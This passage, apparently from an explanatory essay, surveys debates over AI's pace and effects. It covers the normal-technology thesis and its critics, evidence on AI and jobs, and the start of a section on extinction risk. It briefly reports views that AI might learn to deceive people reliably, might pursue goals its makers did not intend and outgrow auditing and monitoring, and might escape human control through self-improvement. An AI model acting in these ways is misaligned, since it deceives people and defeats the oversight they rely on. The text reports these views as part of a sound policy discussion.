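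The absence of a large jump so far favors Christiano slightly at most. Yudkowsky expects the jump when AI crosses some threshold of generality or learns to deceive people reliably, so he would not necessarily expect to have seen it yet. He also doubts that a smooth curve gives much warning. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its models' losses, Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

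Christiano's own definition remains untested, because it concerns world output. OpenAI and Anthropic's $100 billion of revenue is less than 0.1% of the world economy, which is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. Christiano once offered Yudkowsky a bet on this as well, giving a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10%. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

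## The dispute over whether AI is a normal technology

AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, while the world economy has kept growing at about its usual rate. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this gap is unsurprising, because a new ability changes little until people turn it into products, learn to use them and reorganize their work. They expect these steps to take decades.

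The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then become capable enough to get past whatever had been slowing it down.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor mean "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool, not something like a person. They predict that the big economic and social effects will arrive over decades, while people stay in control and spend a growing share of their working time supervising AI. They argue that people should treat AI like other powerful technologies, which they say requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs in controlling it.

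Narayanan and Kapoor's description of current AI, their prediction about future AI, and their prescription for policy could each be right without the others. Today's chatbots could be tools even if the systems of 2035 are something else, and a government that thought the prediction 90% likely to be right might still want strong protection against the 10% chance that it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities, so it is hard to tell how confident a government should be before following their prescription.

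"AI as Normal Technology" describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and does not try to predict what comes after. It draws an analogy with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have thought about life in an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The essay distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from adoption and wider diffusion. Narayanan's slides on the essay give an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and what slows it down.

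| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark scores | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product innovation | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | An impressive ability may be too unreliable to sell |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
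| Diffusion | Highly personalized software | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and customs have to change |

A language model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, and a model that sometimes invents court cases needs someone to check its work.

Adoption can be very slow where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases once hospitals used it.

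Slow adoption can also hold back invention. AI has already learned much of what it can from the internet, so it increasingly has to learn from real use. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brought in better data, but it took more than twenty years because cars that drove poorly couldn't safely practice on every road.

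A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), stresses that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Its example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the downsides of not modernizing have become obvious.

### The electric factory

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main precedent. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts, and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. That often required a new building and new work habits.

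Devine (1983) calls the switch from steam to electricity perhaps the fastest and most complete change in energy use, but it took more than a generation. Factories first used electric motors around 1884, yet steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and in 1929 electric motors supplied 78% of the power. Narayanan and Kapoor date the productivity gains to the 1920s, about forty years after the first factory motors.

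Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were a small part of the economy. If a technology makes 5% of an economy 20% more productive, the whole economy becomes only 1% more productive.

On this timetable, AI should have had little effect so far. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so 2026 corresponds to about 1888, four years after the first factory motor. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted in May that growth was average and unemployment was under 5%, and thought the "normal" view fitted much of the evidence. But the AI Futures Project expects the largest effects only after AI takes over AI research, so it could have predicted the same figures. If ordinary growth by 2026 had a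 95% chance under the "normal" view and an 80% chance under the other, observing it would favor the "normal" view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

The forty-year delay may also be a poor guide to AI. Factory owners had to discover a better layout and wait until it was worth replacing buildings and machinery that still worked. AI mostly runs on computers and phones that people already own, so an office has little to rebuild, though it still has to work out which steps to drop and who checks the results. Offices will probably change faster than factories did. The precedent fits hospitals, power stations and factories better, and the AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers there.

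### Users, hours and output

Both sides quote an American study from August 2024. It found that 40% of adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. The AI Futures Project cites such figures as evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. In other surveys it cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help write code, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

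Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure AI use in hours. According to the same study, people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That works out to a productivity gain of 25% for each hour spent with AI. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to make the whole economy 10% more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the comparison with personal computers is unfair because computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot cheaply.

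The AI Futures Project replies that time spent using something is a poor measure of its importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. The group is also less concerned with how the average worker uses AI than with how AI companies, governments and the military use it. This is a strong reply, at least for the AI companies, since OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI in their work.

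Most people's experience was very different. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" in September. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. Neither observation conflicts with what OpenAI reports, because an average over the whole population would hide heavy use inside a few companies.

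Counts of users and hours don't measure whether companies produce more. The best evidence on that comes from software. In an online note, Narayanan recalled that people had expected output to rise dramatically once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point. They release new features moderately faster, but it remains unclear whether their users are much better off. Narayanan thinks a similar result should be the "default expectation" when AI automates research tasks.

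This precedent is more relevant than electric motors because it concerns AI itself. But if reorganizing work takes decades, as Narayanan believes, a year is too short to show how much AI will eventually change software companies. His theory predicts the lack of clear gains so far, and we would see the same lack if the eventual gains were enormous.

### Whether the limits will hold

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a budget and training sessions before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without needing approval. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Its owner took it down briefly, and people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

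These examples show that caution does not reliably slow adoption. They are weaker evidence about the last stage, because a doctor who gets a quick second opinion still works in the same hospital under the same rules.

The group also doubts that learning from experience has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only reflect how inefficiently AI has learned so far. One reader, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, objected that learners seem to have much of the skill already, perhaps from evolution. That would weaken the comparison, but it wouldn't show that AI must always need so much practice.

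Neither side expects everything to change at a single moment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but thinks it will become extremely fast. They disagree about whether there will be a lasting change in the rate of progress, and the slow spread of earlier technologies does little to rule one out.

The two sides disagree more deeply about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They think human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so better AI also makes people more capable. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, where AI is far better than humans. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

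The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at today's human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best possible forecasters, and in 2010, individual superforecasters would have, but teams of superforecasters using simple software later did better than either.

The May 2026 blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that if a person plus an AI counts as one unit, then by definition AI never surpasses people. Garry Kasparov argued for years after his 1997 loss to a chess computer that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped. The post also cites protein structure prediction, where speed was not the obstacle and accuracy was about 40% with human methods and about 90% with AI. It reports that language models had already passed the median member of the public at forecasting and were catching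 up with superforecasters.

This evidence makes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about human limits look doubtful. It does less damage to their argument about diffusion, since a hospital might take years to reorganize around even a superhuman diagnostician. The post concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about the technology.

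### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that slow diffusion offers little protection against people who misuse AI, because criminals can use it without first reorganizing a company. They were answering Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary regulation. They propose resilience instead, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

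"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, on the grounds that it would be burdensome and would not last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet containing them has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that wanted more than a few months' delay would need to license models and restrict what researchers publish. If developers then used a cheaper training method to get around the controls, the shock would be worse because nobody would have prepared for it.

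Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their model for defending against attackers who use AI. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved the way they distributed repairs, rather than restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been free for years and have become important tools for defenders. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

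They also propose a sliding standard of proof. An intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, if it burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of making laws. This standard is sensible but incomplete, because it depends mainly on how intrusive the intervention is. It should also depend on the size of the harm the intervention might prevent.

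Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience has a practical weakness. It requires governments to pass laws, fund defenses and coordinate many agencies, which they say the American government does badly. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. A few months' delay could help if defenders used it to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. So the two policies can support each other.

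The AI Futures Project raises the harder problem that defenders cannot trust their own tools if the AI systems on both sides have goals their makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing and monitoring to keep such systems under control. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods will work while AI is near the human level but doubts they will work much beyond it.

### Tooze on the comfort of history

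In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) is suspicious of historical analogies. He writes that people who feel uncertain turn to history and usually find a story that ends well. Comparing today's politics to fascism reminds readers that fascism lost, and comparing AI to the nuclear arms race reminds them that governments managed to control the arms race. Readers then underestimate both the danger and how new their situation is.

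The precedent of factory electrification could console people because they know that electrification took decades and turned out well. It may still be accurate, though, and some other precedents are not comforting. Hanson's growth modes, for instance, imply an economy that doubles every few weeks.

Tooze is more persuasive when he criticizes the analogy between the AI race and the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Speculative finance and the pursuit of huge fortunes drive AI but did not drive the bomb. He repeats a colleague's observation that canceling the bomb in the 1940s would not have crashed the stock market. That difference is relevant to whether governments could stop AI. A good way to test any analogy is to check whether both cases share the feature that matters for the question.

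### What the words "normal" and "abnormal" do

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as "almost tautological". They say its core claim is that a long chain of causes connects AI's abilities to its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it does not follow that the chain takes decades, that superintelligence is impossible or that AI will be easy to control. Those claims need their own evidence, and calling all four claims "normal" makes it easy to accept them along with the weaker one.

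Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They added "normal" to offer an alternative to the view that AI is exceptional. The word helps shift the burden of proof, since anyone who disagrees seems to be asking for an exception. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, praised "AI as Normal Technology" as a catchy label and predicted it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

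The label "normal" may also be too broad to reassure anyone very much. Thompson notes that new technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies, put some people out of work and cause a period of chaos before regulators catch up. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider unpredictable social effects normal too. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the AI Narayanan and Kapoor foresee would be highly abnormal, because people would have to debate whether it was conscious and deserved rights.

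Calling AI "abnormal" can also shift the burden of proof, in this case onto skeptics. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) writes that the burden used to lie on people who expected AI to do some new task, but that skeptics should now explain why it could not. AI's record does justify a higher prior that it will learn the next task. But Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that AI's effects will be slow without showing that any task is impossible for it, so theahura is asking them to prove more than they need to.

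The AI Futures Project makes a better argument from the early days of COVID-19. In March 2020 some people extrapolated the growth in cases, while others pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare, and the first group was right. The project grants that other scares proved unfounded, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, but argues that great uncertainty is no reason to act as though a danger did not exist. That is correct, and it supports taking precautions, but it does not make the AI 2027 scenario any more probable.

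Both sides have also protected their views from much of each year's evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because the thesis is about how quickly AI affects society. The AI Futures Project can dismiss slow growth now because it expects the main effects later.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the normal technology framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI improving itself. This position is more conditional than that of the 2025 guide, which said that the framework applied even if AI improved itself. Narayanan still held that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his online note, he also described full self-improvement, in which people no longer have a role, as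 the point where human control could break down. He considers regulating it a better approach than limiting computing power.

The two camps already agreed on many policies, which a government could adopt without deciding whether AI is a normal technology. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they were working with the AI 2027 authors on a joint statement that Nicholas Carlini was organizing. The AI Futures Project called them "maybe 75% allies" and listed shared recommendations, including transparency rules, whistleblower protections, incident reports and international cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor added outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and complained that the federal government had still not acted on such proposals.

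## Job losses and the record of past automation

People have feared for centuries that machines would put them out of work for good. In 1589 Queen Elizabeth I refused to patent a knitting machine because she thought it would turn her subjects into beggars. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes named this worry "technological unemployment", and in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could. Employment never collapsed, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) observes.

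a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* turns this record into an argument about AI. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, so it has a stake in the answer. It points out that about a third of American workers farmed in the early 20th century and only about 2% did by 2017. Farm output nearly tripled, and the people who left farming found work in factories, shops, offices and hospitals. After spreadsheets arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. a16z concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has "to make a much stronger case than frantic handwaving".

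Past automation did cause a lot of hardship. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that factories quickly eliminated handloom weavers' jobs after 1815, and that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. Automation can also help one group of workers and hurt a very similar group. Over the past 40 years, software took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' jobs, which left more skilled work. Their wages rose 39%, but their numbers fell 32%. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the difficult parts, so more people could do the job. Their numbers rose 175%, but their wages fell 13%.

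### How automation has created work

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard explanation of why work did not run out. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Other inventions create new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings workers back into production (the reinstatement effect).

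Suppose there are 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. In the simplest version of the model, workers receive 60% of all income. If machines take over ten more tasks, the workers' share falls to 50%. Total pay is output multiplied by that share, so output has to grow by 20% to keep total pay where it was. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces won't raise output nearly that much, so total pay will fall. But if ten new tasks for people then replace ten old ones that machines did, the workers' share goes back up to 60%.

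Acemoglu and Restrepo reject the assumption that every technology that raises productivity also raises demand for labor. They argue that people kept a large role in the economy because new tasks kept appearing. They report that about half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured new work over a much longer period. The US Census Bureau uses an index of about 30,000 job titles to classify the answers people write on census forms. The researchers compared successive editions to find new titles. Fingernail technicians appeared in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, and by 1950 airplane designer had its own entry in the index. The researchers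 estimate that most Americans now work in specialties introduced since 1940.

They also matched the text of American patents to occupations to find out which inventions led to new work. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails improved what nail technicians could offer, while a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor did part of a mail handler's job. Inventions of the first type led to new job titles and more employment, while those of the second type reduced employment and led to no new titles. The new work therefore came from other inventions and from growing demand, not from automation itself, and nothing guarantees that these sources will create work as fast as automation removes it.

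There is some evidence that they had already begun to fall behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the three decades before their study, displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker than in earlier decades. Autor and colleagues found signs that automation had reduced the demand for labor more since 1980 than before, though they caution that their measures are too rough to settle the matter. a16z's argument looks weaker if the reference class is the last few decades instead of the last two centuries.

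### When machines can do the new work too

Those who expect AI to affect jobs differently from past automation argue that it could interrupt this mechanism. If AI can do every new task as soon as it appears, workers' share of income does not recover. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a claim of this kind in a January 2026 essay, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Earlier machines replaced people in only some tasks.

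Autor and Thompson consider AI's ability to learn from examples profoundly new. Before AI, the main tools that could learn from experience were work animals. Earlier machines, such as sewing machines and pocket calculators, had already done things that only people could do before, and machines had already replaced skilled workers such as weavers. But nobody can write down exact rules for recognizing a friend in a baby photograph or making a convincing argument, so for a long time nobody could program a computer to do either.

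Autor and Thompson still expect new kinds of expertise to emerge. They reject the idea that there is only so much for people to become expert in, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy". But they warn that new expertise may not emerge fast enough, or may be out of reach for the people who lose their jobs. They also take seriously the possibility that human expertise will lose its economic value altogether. The main problem would then be how to distribute income and keep a democracy stable when most adults can't earn much.

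In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and his coauthor Donghyun Suh model the same possibility mathematically. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for the machines, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and the machines reach it, wages collapse, possibly after rising for years.

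Predictions based on what AI can do have often been wrong about jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than radiologists did. Chicago Booth Review reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, judge how urgent each case is and explain the results. Hinton's mistake supports the argument from precedent when AI does only part of a job, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI could do all of it.

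### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which technology eventually made obsolete. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that horses stayed in demand through a great deal of earlier progress. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo along a canal as on a road, so some people expected canals to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport increased the amount of cargo, and demand held up. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to 1 in about three years. But they also brought so much traffic to and from stations that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

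The US horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced horses. The population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, leaving about 3 million horses and mules on farms.

In 1900, someone could have cited centuries of precedent to argue that horses would always have work, and would have been wrong. Canals and railways had replaced horses in some tasks and created new work for them in others, but the internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. The change was not obvious at first. A tractor company wrote in a 1915 booklet that farmers would always have to keep some horses for light jobs, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor.

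This shows that a good record can end when a general substitute arrives, but not that AI will be such a substitute, or when. Leontief himself saw the danger too early. In 1982, when American unemployment was above 10%, he thought it was rising from one business cycle to the next, but it then fell and has mostly stayed far lower.

Economic Forces, an economics newsletter, replies that people differ from horses because customers can spend the money they save from automation on other things that people make. When machines made manufactured goods cheaper, Americans spent more on health care, education and restaurants, which employ many people. Demand for human labor would reach zero only if nobody could buy anything that a person had helped to make, ship, sell or design. In the newsletter's example, AI takes over 85% of the economy and human labor makes up 30% of the cost of the rest. Workers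 would still receive 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. If they receive about 60% today, the economy would have to grow about 13-fold to keep their total pay the same.

But zero is too demanding a test. Demand for horses never reached zero, yet the 85% fall still harmed them badly. The 4.5% is also not really a minimum, because it assumes that people will keep making 15% of their purchases from businesses that employ humans. Economic Forces cites the economist Philip Trammell, who doubts that they will. He argues that as AI invents more products, each one competes with human services for people's money and time, even if people start out preferring the human services. The newsletter accepts that this could happen but argues that the evidence on how people spend rising incomes suggests the opposite.

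### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists think comparative advantage makes lasting mass unemployment close to impossible. In trade theory, where the idea comes from, a poor country can profitably export goods that a rich country could make more efficiently, because the rich country does even better by making something else. Similarly, people might find work even if AI were better than they were at everything.

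Suppose an AI costs $1 an hour to run and writes ten product descriptions in that time, while a person writes one. The AI's descriptions cost 10 cents each, so an employer who can rent as much AI as he likes will pay a person at most 10 cents an hour.

Now suppose that computer chips are scarce, and that an AI can earn $200 an hour designing drugs. Companies will bid up the price of AI to $200 an hour. Ten product descriptions then cost $200, or $20 each, and an employer who still wants them at that price will pay a person up to $20 an hour. The AI is just as good at writing descriptions as before, but it has something better to do. In general:

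highest hourly wage = price of an hour of AI × (person's output per hour / AI's output per hour)

The person's wage depends on the scarcity lasting. If chipmakers build enough chips to bring the price of AI down to $30 an hour, the most a person can earn falls to $3. If they keep building until the price is back to $1, the most a person can earn falls to 10 cents again.

Tasks that AI cannot do would protect wages better. Suppose a client will pay $110 for advice that requires a one-hour meeting with a human adviser and ten hours of research. Working alone, the adviser spends 11 hours and earns $10 an hour. If an AI does the research for $1, she can earn up to $109 for the one-hour meeting. But she now has time for 11 times as many clients. Unless more people want advice, some advisers will lose their jobs, and competition among the rest will push down the price.

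Comparative advantage implies that people can find some work at some wage, but that wage may be less than a person needs to live on. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse that can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile) and a tractor that can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing, and each acre it plows frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if each ton-mile earns 10 cents, the horse brings in only $1 a day, and a farmer who spends $1.50 a day to keep it will get rid of it.

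Lower prices would offset some of the fall in wages. If a person who writes one product description an hour earns only 10 cents for it, he can still buy one with an hour's pay. But he also needs somewhere to live, and AI does not create more land. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but tractors still replaced horses. The essay suggests this was because horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, which tractors had not made cheaper.

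### What the data showed by late 2026

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. This is low, but the rate fell that month because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected it to grow by about 90,000. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the rate can miss some of the people AI puts out of work, though people may also have left the labor force for reasons unrelated to AI.

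The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked the American labor market for signs of disruption. In an April 2026 report that a16z quotes, it called anxiety about AI's current effects on jobs "largely speculative" and found mostly stability in its data.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a company that handles payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed group of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

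1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help with tasks they do themselves. We would expect this pattern if AI were part of the cause.

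Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, explains why junior staff might be the most exposed. In the 1990s, Jason Furman was a junior staff member at the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, and he later chaired it. He thinks AI could now do 95% of the junior job, which was mostly analysis and writing, but could not replace the chair, who spends most of the time in meetings, briefings and speeches.

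But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and their relative decline began in mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. Of the roughly 30 percentage points they have lost since then, about 13 only reversed the boom. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18% relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9% after the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The 9% figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt educated young workers, while the 18% figure is better if education mostly indicates work that AI can do.

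The gap was also much smaller in a large national government survey, at about 2% from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13% in the ADP records. However, *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, used government records on employers and workers and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed industries and states. Hiring there dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly early if AI was the cause, since employers had barely begun to use it.

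In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a rise in unemployment among new graduates, using the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left school, and compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Comparing the same months is important because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. They found no significant rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking generally added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

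The measured change in unemployment depends on the starting year. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. Fairlie and Wu say the pandemic makes it hard to choose a normal year for comparison.

The two main studies can both be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a restaurant has left the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. The ADP data are consistent with this. About 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022, so an 11% fall there reduced total employment for their age group by about 6%. Growth in other jobs offset most of that, so the total fell by only 2%. The argument from precedent also predicts displacement in some occupations and new jobs in others, though the new jobs may not be the ones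 graduates wanted.

### Which side has to reject the null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. In studies of AI and jobs, the null hypothesis is nearly always that AI has had no effect. This gives the benefit of the doubt to people who expect little change, because researchers keep the null hypothesis when the data are unclear.

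The 9% figure from the ADP study shows how much this can matter. Its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, is 5.3 percentage points, so the usual 95% range runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 1%. At the usual standard, an analyst could not reject the null hypothesis that exposure to AI makes no difference, or a null hypothesis of an 18% fall. Analysts who started from either position could therefore report that the data had failed to refute it. Reporting the whole range would be better, as it makes a moderate fall more plausible than either extreme.

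A null hypothesis about the present is also of little use for predicting the future. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that the company's researchers saw no significant impact of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Anthropic's model Claude to automate. He also did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Lichtenberg (2026) presents McCrory's account as a rebuttal of Amodei in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

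McCrory's findings are evidence against the claim that AI is already replacing office workers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which runs until May 2030. Suppose an observer gave the forecast a 50% chance of being right and thought that, if it was, the surge in unemployment was equally likely to come at any time between May 2026 and May 2030. If there is no surge in the first six months, the observer should still give the forecast a 47% chance. That should fall to 33% if there is still no surge by May 2028, and to 20% by May 2029, so the forecast loses most of its credibility late in the period.

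A claim about AI that can do all human work is harder still to test with today's data. Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. They can all keep their jobs if customers want ten times as much of what they produce. If AI automates 99%, people become a hundred times as productive and may still be in demand. At 100%, they have nothing left to do. Employment could therefore stay high until AI could do almost everything. Amodei seemed less reassured a month later, when he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

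McCrory attributes the lack of job losses to AI's uneven abilities. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task. His data therefore cover only partial automation, under which both a16z and its opponents could expect most people to keep working. So far, partial automation by AI has not caused mass unemployment, just as earlier machines did not.

a16z can reasonably ask for strong evidence from people who predict mass unemployment while AI still leaves a lot for people to do. Two centuries of experience support that presumption. But the record contains no machine that could do nearly all human work, so it cannot support the same presumption about AI that could. People who expect such AI still have to show that someone will build it and that it will be cheap enough to replace workers, which also depends on how slowly organizations adopt it.

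Researchers could look for earlier signs than unemployment by tracking who does new tasks, since the mechanism that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe depends on people getting them. Some of the new work still goes to people. Autor and Thompson mention, for example, that American statistical agencies did not recognize the job of forward deployed engineer, someone who adapts software to a customer's needs, until 2025. If companies began giving most new kinds of work to AI from the start, the mechanism would be failing even while unemployment was low.

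## Extinction risk and the absence of precedent

Some researchers think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Economists can count lost jobs and compare them with the jobs that earlier machines took over, but nobody would be left to study human extinction. Any species that studies its own past will find that it has never died out, whether its world is safe or it has merely been lucky, so it is hard to know how much humanity's survival so far should reassure people.

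### What survival reveals about danger

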